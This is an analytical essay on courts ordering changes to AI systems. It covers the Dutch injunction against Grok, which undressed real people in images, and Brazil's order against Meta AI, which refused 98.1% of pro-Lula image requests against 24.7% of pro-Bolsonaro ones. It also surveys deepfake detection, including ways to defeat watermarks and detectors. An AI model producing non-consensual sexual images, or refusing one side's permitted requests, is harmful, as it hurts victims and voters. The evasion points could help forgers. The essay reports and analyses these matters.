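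Posner's formula gives the same answer. The companies said that Grok no longer made these images and that they did not want it to, so by their own account an order would do them almost no harm. When Hd is close to zero, so is the threshold Hd / (Hp + Hd), and a reasonable doubt is easily enough to exceed it. Messer similarly pointed out that the companies would never have to pay the penalties if their claims were true.

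The order is probably more burdensome than the companies admitted. A filter strict enough to satisfy the court will also refuse some lawful requests, such as a swimwear brand's request to edit pictures of models who have agreed to it. Nobody at the hearing spoke for those users.

The evidence on child abuse imagery was weaker. The girl in the image was not real, her age was uncertain and there was no explicit nudity, so Messer left open whether the image was illegal. The judge banned such imagery anyway, because users could evidently push Grok towards the limit of what is legal. Nobody has a legitimate interest in making these pictures, so the ban is easier to defend than an order restraining a newspaper on so little proof, which would be reckless.

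### What the court ordered

The order bans xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which its tool partly or wholly undresses people who live in the Netherlands and have not explicitly consented. It also bans xAI from making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child abuse imagery in the Netherlands. X's Irish subsidiary may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban. X Corp. faces the same restriction, but only for the undressing ban.

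All three companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied, and explain how. Each owes a penalty of €100,000 for every day or part of a day it disobeys, up to €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach that limit after 100 days and then owe nothing more for disobeying unless a court set a new penalty. The companies also had to pay €2,226.57 in legal costs, including a €735 court fee.

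The court's wording shows signs of haste. In the official Dutch text from the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the clause on X Corp.'s written confirmation refers to xAI's penalty instead of X Corp.'s own ban, and the Irish company's clause refers to X Corp.'s confirmation. The text sets no deadline for these confirmations, although Jahangir reported that they were due within ten working days of service. The intention is clear enough, but a company that wanted to dispute a penalty could start with this wording.

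A more serious gap is that no independent party checks compliance. The court did not appoint an expert or describe a test that Grok had to pass. Offlimits itself would presumably have to keep testing Grok and then claim the money, and the companies would dispute its screenshots again.

### Who makes the images, and can anyone stop them all?

xAI argued that users make the images and that Grok is merely their instrument. Others had taken the same view, including Ireland's communications minister, who said in January that responsibility lay with users and not with X. Messer did not decide whether xAI was liable for the pictures, and did not need to. An injunction is about the next image, and xAI controls what Grok will produce, so xAI is the obvious party to prevent it.

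That reasoning is hard to fault. Unlike a camera maker, which cannot see what its customers photograph, xAI runs Grok on systems it controls and can refuse any request, even when the user is also at fault. Pursuing users one at a time could not have kept up with 3 million images in 11 days. xAI has sued at least one user. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse imagery.

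The companies' argument that nobody can guarantee complete prevention deserved a fuller answer. Messer mainly treated it as contradicting their other claim, that Grok could not make these images. The two claims do conflict, but complete prevention probably is impossible for any general image tool. If filters had stopped 99.9% of the images in the estimate, about 270 a day would still have got through worldwide, and one image of a Dutch resident is enough for a day's penalty.

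xAI could reply that the order punishes it for a failure no engineer can rule out. But it has another way to comply, which is to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people altogether, or at least from changing their clothes. The order leaves that choice to the company. If xAI keeps a profitable feature that it knows will sometimes undress strangers, it seems fair that it should bear the cost of the failures.

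### A Dutch order with worldwide effect

For the undressing images, the Amsterdam judge's authority to give orders to companies in California, Texas and Dublin came largely from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people sue the company responsible for their personal data in the country where they live, and a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. The companies' privacy policies listed xAI and the Irish subsidiary as responsible for the data of people in the Netherlands.

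The claim over child abuse imagery needed a different legal basis because an invented child has no personal data. The court could hear the claim against the Irish company because the alleged harm occurred in the Netherlands. It could also hear the claims against the American companies because they were closely enough connected to that claim.

The judgment looks weak where it treats Offlimits as the person whose data the companies process, because Offlimits is a foundation and Grok cannot generate undressed images of it. The GDPR lets nonprofits act for individuals in some cases, so the court could probably have given a better reason.

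The undressing ban protects only people who live in the Netherlands, but it may in practice apply everywhere. Grok cannot detect where the woman in a photograph lives, and blocking Dutch users would not stop a user in Texas from uploading a picture of someone from Utrecht. According to Offlimits (2026), xAI can therefore no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world.

That is the winning side's reading, which the order does not state explicitly. In theory, xAI could check where each person lives or whether she has consented, and keep undressing anyone the order does not protect. In practice, either check would be so difficult that switching off the function is simpler. Messer accepted that pictures of Dutch residents cause harm in the Netherlands even when X Corp. helps to spread them abroad. But the judge refused to rule on images of fictional children distributed outside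 the country, so the order against X Corp. is narrower.

The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks depended on where the user was, while the Dutch order depends on where the victim lives, so only the Dutch approach protects victims from users abroad. That approach also lets one national court set the rule for a product used worldwide. Few people will mind a rule against undressing strangers, but it would be much more worrying if a court applied the same logic to mockery of its own country's politicians.

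It is unclear whether the companies appealed, complied or paid any penalty. An appeal would not have suspended the order, because Messer made it enforceable immediately. xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions to the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in a separate case in July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

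### Eleven weeks after the peak

The order came 77 days after the end of the period in which Grok made an estimated 3 million sexualised images. It did not require X to find and delete the images already posted, so each victim still had to report the pictures of herself.

The court proceedings took 35 of the 87 days between the launch and the order. Offlimits took 37 days to send its first letter and waited another 15 for an answer, partly because Dutch law expects a foundation to try negotiation first. The hearing was 21 days after the application, and the judgment came 14 days later. If Offlimits had applied on 3 January, when the story became international news, the same court timetable would have led to an order on 7 February, still a month too late to prevent the worst of the harm.

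A claimant can also lose by waiting. On 29 July 2026, xAI asked a federal judge to suspend a Minnesota law that forbids companies to let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. The law had been signed almost three months earlier and was due to take effect in three days. Judge Donovan Frank refused, reasoning that such a delay suggested no immediate harm, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*. But by early October an appeals court had blocked the law, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Offlimits had waited 52 days after the launch and might have faced the same objection if its test in March had produced nothing.

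Even a late order had some value. In a test on 9 March, ten weeks after the launch and seven after the last announced safeguards, Grok still undressed a real person on request, and no regulator in Europe had ordered it to stop. The court banned this 17 days later and set a penalty for each day of non-compliance. The European Commission had opened its investigation two months before that ruling, and it was still pending on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that same week.

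The slow inquiries can still find out things that a summary hearing cannot. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of its first three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item". Offlimits could show with one photograph that Grok's safeguards had failed, but an investigator would need access to X's internal documents to establish why the company had never assessed the tool.

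## Can a court change how a feed or an AI assistant works before a vote?

The Amsterdam order against Grok banned images that hardly anyone would defend. Courts have also tried to change how systems handle lawful material, such as which posts a feed recommends or which requests an AI assistant accepts. Judges in Brazil and the Netherlands ordered Meta to make such changes shortly before national elections. The Brazilian order probably helped fix a lopsided AI tool before the vote, but the court could not confirm much else by then. The Dutch order changed nothing until ten weeks after the election.

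### Seventeen commands in a day

President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro were competing in the second round of Brazil's presidential election, due on 25 October 2026. That month Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, was refusing to make campaign images for Lula but making them for Bolsonaro. Brasil de Fato's *IA da Meta bloqueia criação de imagens com nome de Lula* (2026) reports that a press test inside WhatsApp had this result. Tests that Lula's campaign ran on 13 October had the same result.

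Panho (2026) reported in *IA da Meta favorece campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro* that Lula's coalition filed a complaint against Meta with the TSE on 14 October. As well as complaining about the assistant, the coalition accused Meta of selectively limiting the reach of posts by the coalition and its supporters, wrongly restricting the coalition's advertising account, and neglecting fake profiles and unlabelled AI content.

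Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze granted part of the request on 15 October, ten days before the vote. He gave Meta 24 hours to correct its systems and set a daily penalty of R$500,000 (roughly $100,000), according to *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026) by Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet. *TSE referenda liminar de Bellizze e manda Meta dar tratamento igualitário* (Borges, 2026) reports that the full court unanimously confirmed the interim order on 16 October. That summer, the same court had taken two months to confirm an order about one football video.

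The order contained 17 commands. The table shows the main ones, with the court's verdict on each from November.

| What Meta had to do | Did it comply? |
|---|---|
| Stop reducing the reach, recommendation or search visibility of either side's political posts without a legitimate reason | In part: it gave only general assurances |
| Stop applying the limits on official campaign accounts to other people's accounts | Yes, except for joint posts |
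| Have a person review automatic restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts | In part |
| Lift wrongful restrictions on Lula's advertising account and deliver the promotion he had paid for | Yes |
| Suspend election advertisements from buyers whom the law does not allow to place them | Late |
| Finish investigating 255 suspected fake profiles | Late |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Yes |
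| Repair the labelling of synthetic content | Meta did not prove it |
| Apply the same criterion to both candidates in Meta AI | In part |
| Report within 48 hours on what it had done | No |

The legal basis was Article 9-D of the campaign rules, which gives platforms a duty of care for the integrity of the election. The TSE described the commands as telling Meta to refrain, adjust and repair, without interfering in what anyone said. That description is mostly accurate, and leaving speech alone is the main attraction of such an order. But one command did affect speech, because it required Meta to take down new synthetic content during the ban around voting day.

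### Why the assistant refused one candidate

Meta said it was temporarily blocking images of all candidates to comply with the election rules, and the difference came from an isolated fault it had already fixed. If so, the assistant was blocking images of Lula as Meta intended, and the fault was that it made images of his opponent. On 15 October, Bellizze accepted that the control had failed, but he did not think there was enough evidence that the failure was deliberate or recurrent.

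Data that Meta filed during the case made the fault look much bigger and hard to call isolated. Before the correction, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests for images supporting Lula, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*. A request for a pro-Bolsonaro image was therefore about 40 times as likely to succeed (75.3% against 1.9%).

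Both figures count requests, not people, so a Lula supporter who tried five wordings and failed each time would add five refusals, while a Bolsonaro supporter might stop after one success. But repeated attempts can plausibly explain only a small part of such a gap. The percentages also don't show how many images reached voters.

The huge gap may be unintentional. Meta told the court on 19 October that it had taken extra steps to make the assistant reject requests containing the candidates' first names, according to *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* (Pontes, 2026). One possible cause, though this is a guess, is a filter that looked for "Lula" and "Bolsonaro". It would catch nearly every request about the president, whom everyone calls Lula, but miss many about the senator, whose supporters can simply write "Flávio".

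Angelo Longo Ferraro, a lawyer for Lula's coalition, argued that Meta called everything a mistake without explaining why the mistakes hurt only one side, according to Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*. One-sided errors by the assistant alone are weak evidence of intent, because one broken filter will keep failing in the same direction. Several unrelated faults that all hurt Lula would be stronger evidence. However, his campaign had no reason to look for faults that hurt his opponent, so somebody neutral would have to check for faults affecting either side.

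Journalists seem to have started the repair, and the court seems to have pushed it further. *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Meta had already restricted some requests after questions about the tool. Panho reported that problems remained after Meta's first correction, and Meta did not tell the court about the change to first names until after Bellizze's order. Even then, Bellizze found that Meta had reduced the difference but had not proved that it treated the candidates identically.

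The command on Meta AI was easy to justify on thin evidence. Meta said it did not want the assistant to make images of any candidate, so a wrongful order would have hardly harmed it, much as in the Grok case. The command also left Meta free to treat the candidates equally by refusing both. Bolsonaro's supporters lost their images without Lula's supporters gaining any. Bolsonaro joined the case as an interested third party, but the court held that he had to accept the case as it stood when he joined.

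### What the court could not see

It was much harder to tell whether Meta was treating the two campaigns' posts equally. Bellizze had observed that election law guarantees equal rules and criteria, not equal results. This is sensible, since one candidate may make better videos, but it means reach figures alone cannot prove a breach. A candidate's audience might fall by a third because of a hidden restriction, a dull week of posts or a rival's popular clip.

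Meta's reply of 19 October contained no data on reach. In November, Meta argued that outside studies alleging bias had not accounted for repeat views by the same person or for differences between the campaigns' digital strategies. Both objections are reasonable, but Meta has the data that could settle them.

Meta gave the court technical documents on how its algorithms distribute posts, which the court kept secret. Lula's lawyers could see other files, some only at the court and without making copies. Companies have good reasons to protect such documents, especially from people who want to manipulate a feed. But Lula's side, which had the strongest motive to find a flaw in Meta's account, could not examine the most relevant evidence, and the procedure did not allow a neutral expert to examine it either.

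The judges also had to rely on what Meta told them about joint posts, which two Instagram accounts publish together. Brazilian election law limits how official campaign accounts may appear on platforms, and Meta was applying the same limits to people who posted jointly with a campaign. Meta said Instagram's design made it impossible to restrict a post for the campaign but not for the co-author. The court accepted this because the limit was the same for both candidates. Meta may be right, but nobody tested the claim. An equal limit also does more harm to a campaign that relies heavily on joint posts.

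Missing labels were easier to count. Meta checked the 1,204 posts listed in the complaint. It removed 720, found that 270 already had the right label and classified 214 as not electoral. By Meta's own count, the complaint was unfounded for four in ten posts, a high share for a list that a presidential campaign had prepared for court. Some of the 720 may have broken the ban on deepfakes, but removing those that only lacked a label may have been overblocking.

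### A fine for nine days

On 19 October, Bellizze gave Meta another 24 hours to provide the information and doubled the daily penalty to R$1 million. Meta replied that night, denying any favouritism and asking for an urgent meeting. The court met the company and both campaigns the next day, according to Meio News' *TSE reúne Meta e campanhas de Lula e Flávio após queixas* (2026). On 22 October, three days before the vote, Fontes' *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (2026) reported that electoral prosecutors had since asked for a fine.

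The full court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, about $1.5 million, on 10 November, 16 days after the vote. The fine covers three days at R$500,000 a day and six at R$1 million, which would fit the nine days from 17 October, just after the first deadline, to polling day.

The court based the penalty on Meta's conduct as a whole, not on a count of failed commands. It considered the delay, the incomplete compliance and the poor quality of the information, some of which came in English, in aggregated figures or as general statements. Macia adds that Meta had replaced some of the court's deadlines with its own. This approach stops a company from escaping a serious penalty by carrying out sixteen easy commands and ignoring the one that matters. But Meta cannot tell how much each failure added to the penalty, or which one to fix first next time.

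The judges also refused requests from Lula's coalition for a higher fine of R$10 million and a finding that Meta had offended the dignity of the court. They did not find that Meta had meant to favour a candidate, because that would need robust proof of intent, which a summary procedure without expert evidence could not produce. The fine did not require proof of intent, since a periodic penalty punishes disobedience whatever the motive.

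The court was right not to declare that a foreign company had tried to influence the election, because even with such striking refusal rates, the ruling would have rested on a few weeks of paperwork. Richter reported that the court would keep investigating whether Meta favoured a candidate, with no date for a final judgment.

The judges also held that the case could continue after the election. Otherwise a company could ignore any order in the last week of a campaign and have the case dismissed on the Monday after the vote. But R$7.5 million is a small sum for a company of Meta's size, and Meta filed the most useful information, its consolidated report on all the commands, only after the second round.

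Meta's refusal rates show why companies might prefer to file vague reports. The rates came from Meta's own records and undermined its explanation far more than the campaign's handful of tests did. A court that wants precise numbers therefore has to give companies more to lose by being vague, as the TSE tried to do.

### A Dutch order that missed its election

In the Dutch case, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom relied on the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling, meaning one that does not choose posts by analysing the user's behaviour and interests. The case did not depend on proof that Meta had favoured anyone.

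On 2 October 2025, 27 days before a parliamentary election, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court found that Facebook and Instagram did not comply with the Act. The judge gave Meta's Irish subsidiary two weeks to make two changes (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026). A user's choice of feed had to last when the user moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. The choice also had to be easy to reach from specified home pages and from Reels, the section for short videos. The subsidiary would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million.

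The judge considered the case urgent, and the appeal court later agreed. Bits of Freedom wanted to stop an ongoing breach that affected users' freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. The approaching election made the case more urgent because the risks to society that the Act addresses were especially acute then.

The two weeks ended on 16 October. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. The court later said it had implicitly accepted that two weeks was not realistic. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 69 days after the vote. About 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March while engineers dealt with technical problems.

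This duty had applied to Meta since August 2023, so the company had already had two years to comply. Changing the menus of two huge apps takes longer than deleting a post, and a rushed update can break other features. But the suspension spared Meta the consequences of its delay during the weeks when, on the court's own reasoning, the risks were greatest.

On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million. The judges thought €5 million gave Meta too little incentive to comply, given its finances and how soon it would reach that limit. At €100,000 a day from 1 January, Meta would have reached the old maximum on 19 February and would reach the new one on 10 April. In theory, Meta might owe the penalty for all of those days, because the order requires full compliance and some users were still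 waiting. The appeal judgment did not settle whether Meta owed anything.

Meta argued that the urgency ended with the election. The court disagreed, because the alleged breach and the users' interest in ending it had both continued. For this appeal only, Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the Act. It still disputes the finding and has announced full proceedings, but no court has yet ruled on the merits.

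Two of Bits of Freedom's complaints on appeal show how hard it is to write a precise order for a system. It complained that the small "v" that opens the feed menu in parts of Instagram was too obscure. The court replied that this is a common symbol for a dropdown menu, which seems fair. Its more serious complaint was that Meta had removed essential functions for people who chose the feed without profiling. The court did not consider this, because the group had attached no claim to it. A company can comply fully with such an order and still make the new choice unpleasant to use, unless the claimant anticipates this and asks the judge to forbid it.

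### Which orders outsiders can check

| | Brazil, 2026 | Netherlands, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between order and vote | 10 days | 27 days |
| Changes before the vote | Several, including a narrower gap in Meta AI | None |
| Main evidence of compliance | Meta's own reports and data | What users see in the app |
| Penalty | R$7.5 million | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million |
| Who receives it | A public fund for political parties | Bits of Freedom |

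An order to change how a feed or an AI assistant works can affect millions of users and posts that nobody has written yet. But the judge may find compliance harder to check than with a takedown order, which covers a single post whose link anyone can open. How much this matters depends on what the order requires.

Most of the Dutch order is easy to check. A user can choose the feed without profiling, close and reopen the app, and see whether the choice has lasted. Bits of Freedom also has a financial reason to keep checking, because it would receive any penalty. In Brazil the fine goes to the party fund, not to Lula's party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026). That is wise in an election, because paying one candidate would encourage both to sue for campaign money.

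Outsiders can also check an AI assistant for bias by sending it matching requests about both candidates. At the refusal rates before the correction, five requests about each would normally have been enough. The assistant would have refused all five about Bolsonaro in less than one in a thousand such tests, and all five about Lula in about nine in ten. A smaller bias takes more requests to detect. If the assistant refused 98% of requests about one candidate and 95% about the other, a tester would need nearly 600 requests about each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few volunteers could still send that many in a day, unless the company noticed and blocked their accounts.

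Outside testing cannot reliably show that a feed treats two campaigns equally, because outsiders cannot see which posts the system considered or why it rejected some of them. A judge who wants an answer before the vote would have to specify in the order which records to produce and in what format and language, and have someone competent ready to read them. Bellizze asked for technical information on reach, but Meta supplied only part of it.

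In the last days of a campaign, a court can more safely order a company to switch off a faulty function than to build a new one. Meta could make its assistant refuse more requests within days, but its new menus took three months. Claims that require new engineering therefore need to start much earlier. Bits of Freedom's complaint concerned a permanent feature of the apps and did not depend on anything a candidate said, so a group with a similar claim can file it before a campaign begins.

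## How can anyone tell within hours whether a recording is fake?

Nobody disputed that AI had made Grok's images or the video of Lula's football match, and under a strict ban a judge need not ask whether a clip fooled anyone. A leaked recording in which a candidate seems to discuss buying votes over the phone is harder to judge, because the case depends on whether the call took place. Within minutes, software can check a file for hidden marks, signed records and traces of AI. Finding the original recording or getting a forensic analyst's opinion usually takes longer but is often more useful.

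### Watermarks and signed records

Provenance data means signed records or embedded marks that show where a file came from and what has happened to it since. An AI company can embed a watermark, a pattern too faint for people to notice, in everything its tools produce. In a picture, the best-known system, Google DeepMind's SynthID, spreads tiny changes across the pixels so that its software can usually still detect the pattern after cropping or ordinary compression. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it was adding such watermarks to its images, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026). A check takes seconds, but each system's software normally finds only its own marks, so a judge may need several checks.

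If the software finds a watermark, that is strong evidence that an AI tool was used on the file, because false alarms can be made very rare. W-Bench, a 2025 benchmark listed in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), tests how many watermarks survive editing when the software is allowed at most one false alarm per thousand unmarked files. But a watermark doesn't show how much of the file AI made. Sharpening a genuine photograph with an AI tool may leave the same watermark as generating the whole scene. A politician's aide could therefore run a real, damaging picture through such a tool and then cite the watermark as evidence that the picture is fake.

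A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Some tools for making fakes don't add a watermark, and heavy editing can destroy one. Suppose that half of the disputed files are fake and a fifth of the fakes carry a readable watermark. If the software finds no watermark in a file, the probability that the file is fake falls only from 50% to 44%. Careful forgers will choose tools that don't add watermarks, so the probability should fall even less in the cases that matter most.

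Signed records can help show that a file is genuine. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard. A camera that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made the picture, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Compatible editing programs add their own signed entries. Anyone with the right software can check the signatures in seconds, and if somebody has changed the picture without recording the change, the hash no longer matches.

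Most disputed files probably carry no such record. Screenshots don't preserve it, and some platforms strip it from uploaded files. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) noted that provenance systems were still far from widely or consistently adopted. A whistleblower may also delete the record because it could help identify the phone. Even a valid signature proves only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, so a signing camera pointed at a screen will validly sign a picture of a fake.

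### What automated detectors get right

Developers train a detector on thousands of files known to be real or fake, and it then scores new ones in seconds or minutes. One speech detector often treats unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake, according to *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026). This clue can mislead, because a forger can add background noise to a fake and a podcaster can remove it from a real recording.

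Accuracy therefore depends on how closely the disputed file resembles the training data. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) gives the example of a video detector that scored around 99% on two controlled collections and about 80% on deepfakes gathered from the internet. (The score, known as AUC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file, so 50% is guessing.)

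The best-known test on circulating material, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. Three open-source detectors got between 61% and 69% of the files right, and the best commercial one got 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) later reached 81% by better tuning one of the simple open-source methods. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since, so these figures are out of date.

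*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the test that most closely matches election cases. It covered detectors from universities, governments and companies, using political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. The paid tools did better than the free ones, but every detector struggled, and simple changes to the file could defeat them, especially for video.

An audio detector can do very well on one test and poorly on another. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares 16 existing detectors on several collections of recordings. Their error rates ranged from 0.03% to 11% on In-the-Wild, a set of internet clips of politicians and celebrities, and from 10% to 37% on ADD 2022, which includes noisy, low-quality recordings. The detector with the 0.03% error rate on In-the-Wild had a 32% error rate on ADD 2022. In-the-Wild is several years old and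 freely available, so developers have had plenty of time to tune their detectors to it. A vendor who tells a court that its tool is 99% accurate may be quoting a real test result that is a poor guide to how the tool will perform on the recording in dispute.

Compression causes much of the difficulty in detecting fake recordings. Messaging apps and phone networks discard detail to save bandwidth, which can hide the traces of AI or leave marks that look like them. Clean-up software can have the same effect. In *AUDDT* (2025), a speech detector that scored above 90% on standard collections flagged 82% of genuine recordings as fake after software had enhanced them.

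Rare languages are a smaller problem than that detector's results suggest. It scored only 26% on a Japanese collection, far worse than guessing, but *AT-ADD* (2026) compared 58 languages and found a modest gap. The five best systems' F1 scores (which combine missed fakes and false alarms) averaged 81.7% on languages with little training data and 86.8% on the most common ones. The best system lost less than two points. The way a clip was made and recorded seems to matter at least as much as its language. A Khmer or Slovak recording still deserves extra caution, because a court is unlikely to have the best system or an analyst who speaks the language.

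Partial edits are harder to find than complete fakes. If someone replaces one word in a ten-minute speech, a single score for the whole file may miss the change because nearly all of the recording is genuine. Wojciak and anlen describe similar edits to pictures, including one of Ukrainian children holding signs connected with the Azov military unit. In such cases a judge should have the tool test the disputed words or part of the picture, as well as the whole file.

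### The original footage and the people who analyse it

Many fakes start from real footage, so finding the source can settle a case quickly. A fact-checker takes still frames from a video and searches the internet for earlier copies. If an earlier copy shows the same candidate in the same room and tie saying something else, the fact-checker doesn't need a detector. The search may take ten minutes or fail after two days. It cannot succeed for a scene that AI invented completely, and a genuine secret recording may also have no earlier copy online.

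The court can also order the uploader to produce the earliest copy they have. This helps because analysts often receive a much worse one. In a Bolivian case, according to Wojciak and anlen, the file was a recording of an alleged WhatsApp conversation playing on another device. A complainant may also have evidence that isn't affected by file compression, such as travel records or witnesses showing that a candidate never attended an alleged meeting.

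Listening to a recording is a poor way for a judge to tell whether it is fake. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into real and AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance. Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

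Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can also send suspicious clips to trained analysts through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights organisation WITNESS has run since March 2023. Forensic experts examine the clips with their own tools, and WITNESS explains the findings in plain language. In the pilot, about 40 experts examined dozens of clips, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

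The analysts can catch software's mistakes. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video presented as evidence against protesters, and they found that the tool had reacted to ordinary editing, namely blurred sections and a red circle. To check a recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made its own AI copy of his voice and compared it with the recording. This method needs skill, time and plenty of genuine speech, so it works less well for people who are rarely recorded, such as a village mayor.

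Even so, WITNESS found that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, for reasons including heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. People probably send the Force their hardest clips, so the share might be lower across all complaints to a court. But the tools fail on the kinds of faults that leaked political recordings tend to have. The TRIED report by anlen and Wojciak (2025) describes poor video from the Philippines, loud music behind an alleged recording of Georgia's president, and walkie-talkie audio from Sudan.

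WITNESS calls the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's analysis "timely", but a judge with a 24-hour deadline needs to know how many hours it will take. A court could agree on a turnaround time in contracts with several laboratories before the campaign. The contracts should let an expert answer "I can't tell", because an expert who has to choose between real and fake will sometimes guess.

### What a detector's flag is worth

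Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. The chance that a flagged file is fake also depends on the base rate, the share of all files before the body that are fake, so a flag does not by itself mean a 95% chance of fakery. The table shows the results for 1,000 files.

| Share of files that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is fake |
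|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The detector is the same in every row. When fakes are rare, the genuine files it wrongly flags outnumber the fakes it catches, even if it wrongly flags only a small percentage of genuine files. In the earlier example with Posner's formula, the judge should block a disputed recording if the chance that it is fake exceeds about 29%. For a flagged recording, that chance is well above 29% if 10% of all recordings are fake, and just below it if 2% are.

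A single base rate of fakes for all complaints would be misleading, because videos of film stars endorsing a mayor are nearly always fake, while leaked calls are often real. The court's own decisions can also change the rate. If a flag is enough to win an order, more politicians will complain about genuine recordings, hoping they will be wrongly flagged, and a flagged recording will then be less likely to be fake.

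The 5% is also an assumption. If the disputed file is enhanced speech and the detector wrongly flags 82% of such files, as in *AUDDT*, a flag raises the chance of a fake from 50% to only 52%, even if the detector catches 90% of fakes. An analyst can check for this within hours by taking, say, 20 genuine recordings of the same speaker, giving them the same compression and background noise, and running the detector on them. If it flags 12 of them, the court should ignore its flag on the disputed file.

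Running a second detector helps much only if its errors differ from the first one's. At a base rate of 10%, the first detector flags 90 fakes and 45 genuine files. If the second is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it flags 81 of those fakes but only about 2 of the genuine files, and the chance that a file flagged by both is fake rises from 67% to 97%. If it makes exactly the same errors, it flags all 135 files again and the chance stays at 67%. If it flags 81 of the fakes but also 60% of the 45 genuine files, the chance rises only to 75%.

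Detectors can make the same errors even when they work differently. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* examined three that rely on distinct clues, and all three gave high fake scores to genuine recordings after heavy compression. If a forwarded voice message has been heavily compressed, flags from all three may therefore be little stronger evidence of a fake than a flag from one. It is better to add evidence with different sources of error, such as phone records showing no call between the two people that day.

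### Calling a real recording fake

The same doubt also helps people who falsely claim that a real recording is fake, an advantage that lawyers and political scientists call the liar's dividend. According to anlen and Wojciak, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, but the Force's experts confirmed that it was real. The experts found this hard to demonstrate because an analyst cannot point to the absence of manipulation the way they can point to a trace of it.

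Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well falsely calling a recording fake works against video. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the scandal misinformation gained support among people who had read about it, but the tactic largely failed with people who had seen it on video.

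Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake clearly benefited the politician in it. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more likely to think somebody had manipulated the clip.

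This result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment had no group that read no response. Part of the gap may therefore come from the damage an apology does by confirming the scandal. The researchers estimated that belief that the clip was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. The participants were also mostly students judging foreign politicians they hardly knew. American voters who watched someone familiar may have been harder to fool.

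However, people may be becoming more suspicious of recordings, which helps liars who dismiss genuine ones as fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared listening tests from 2021 and 2026, the later one with 1,768 people. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, from 73% to 71%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 73% to 64%. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found instead that people were too ready to accept fake audio. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the test, so a judge can't correct for it.

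A fast court can increase the liar's dividend, which is the benefit someone gains by calling a real recording fake. A candidate who says "deepfake" has only his own word, but after an interim order he can say that a judge agreed with him. If the court has not decided whether the recording is real, it should say so in the order.

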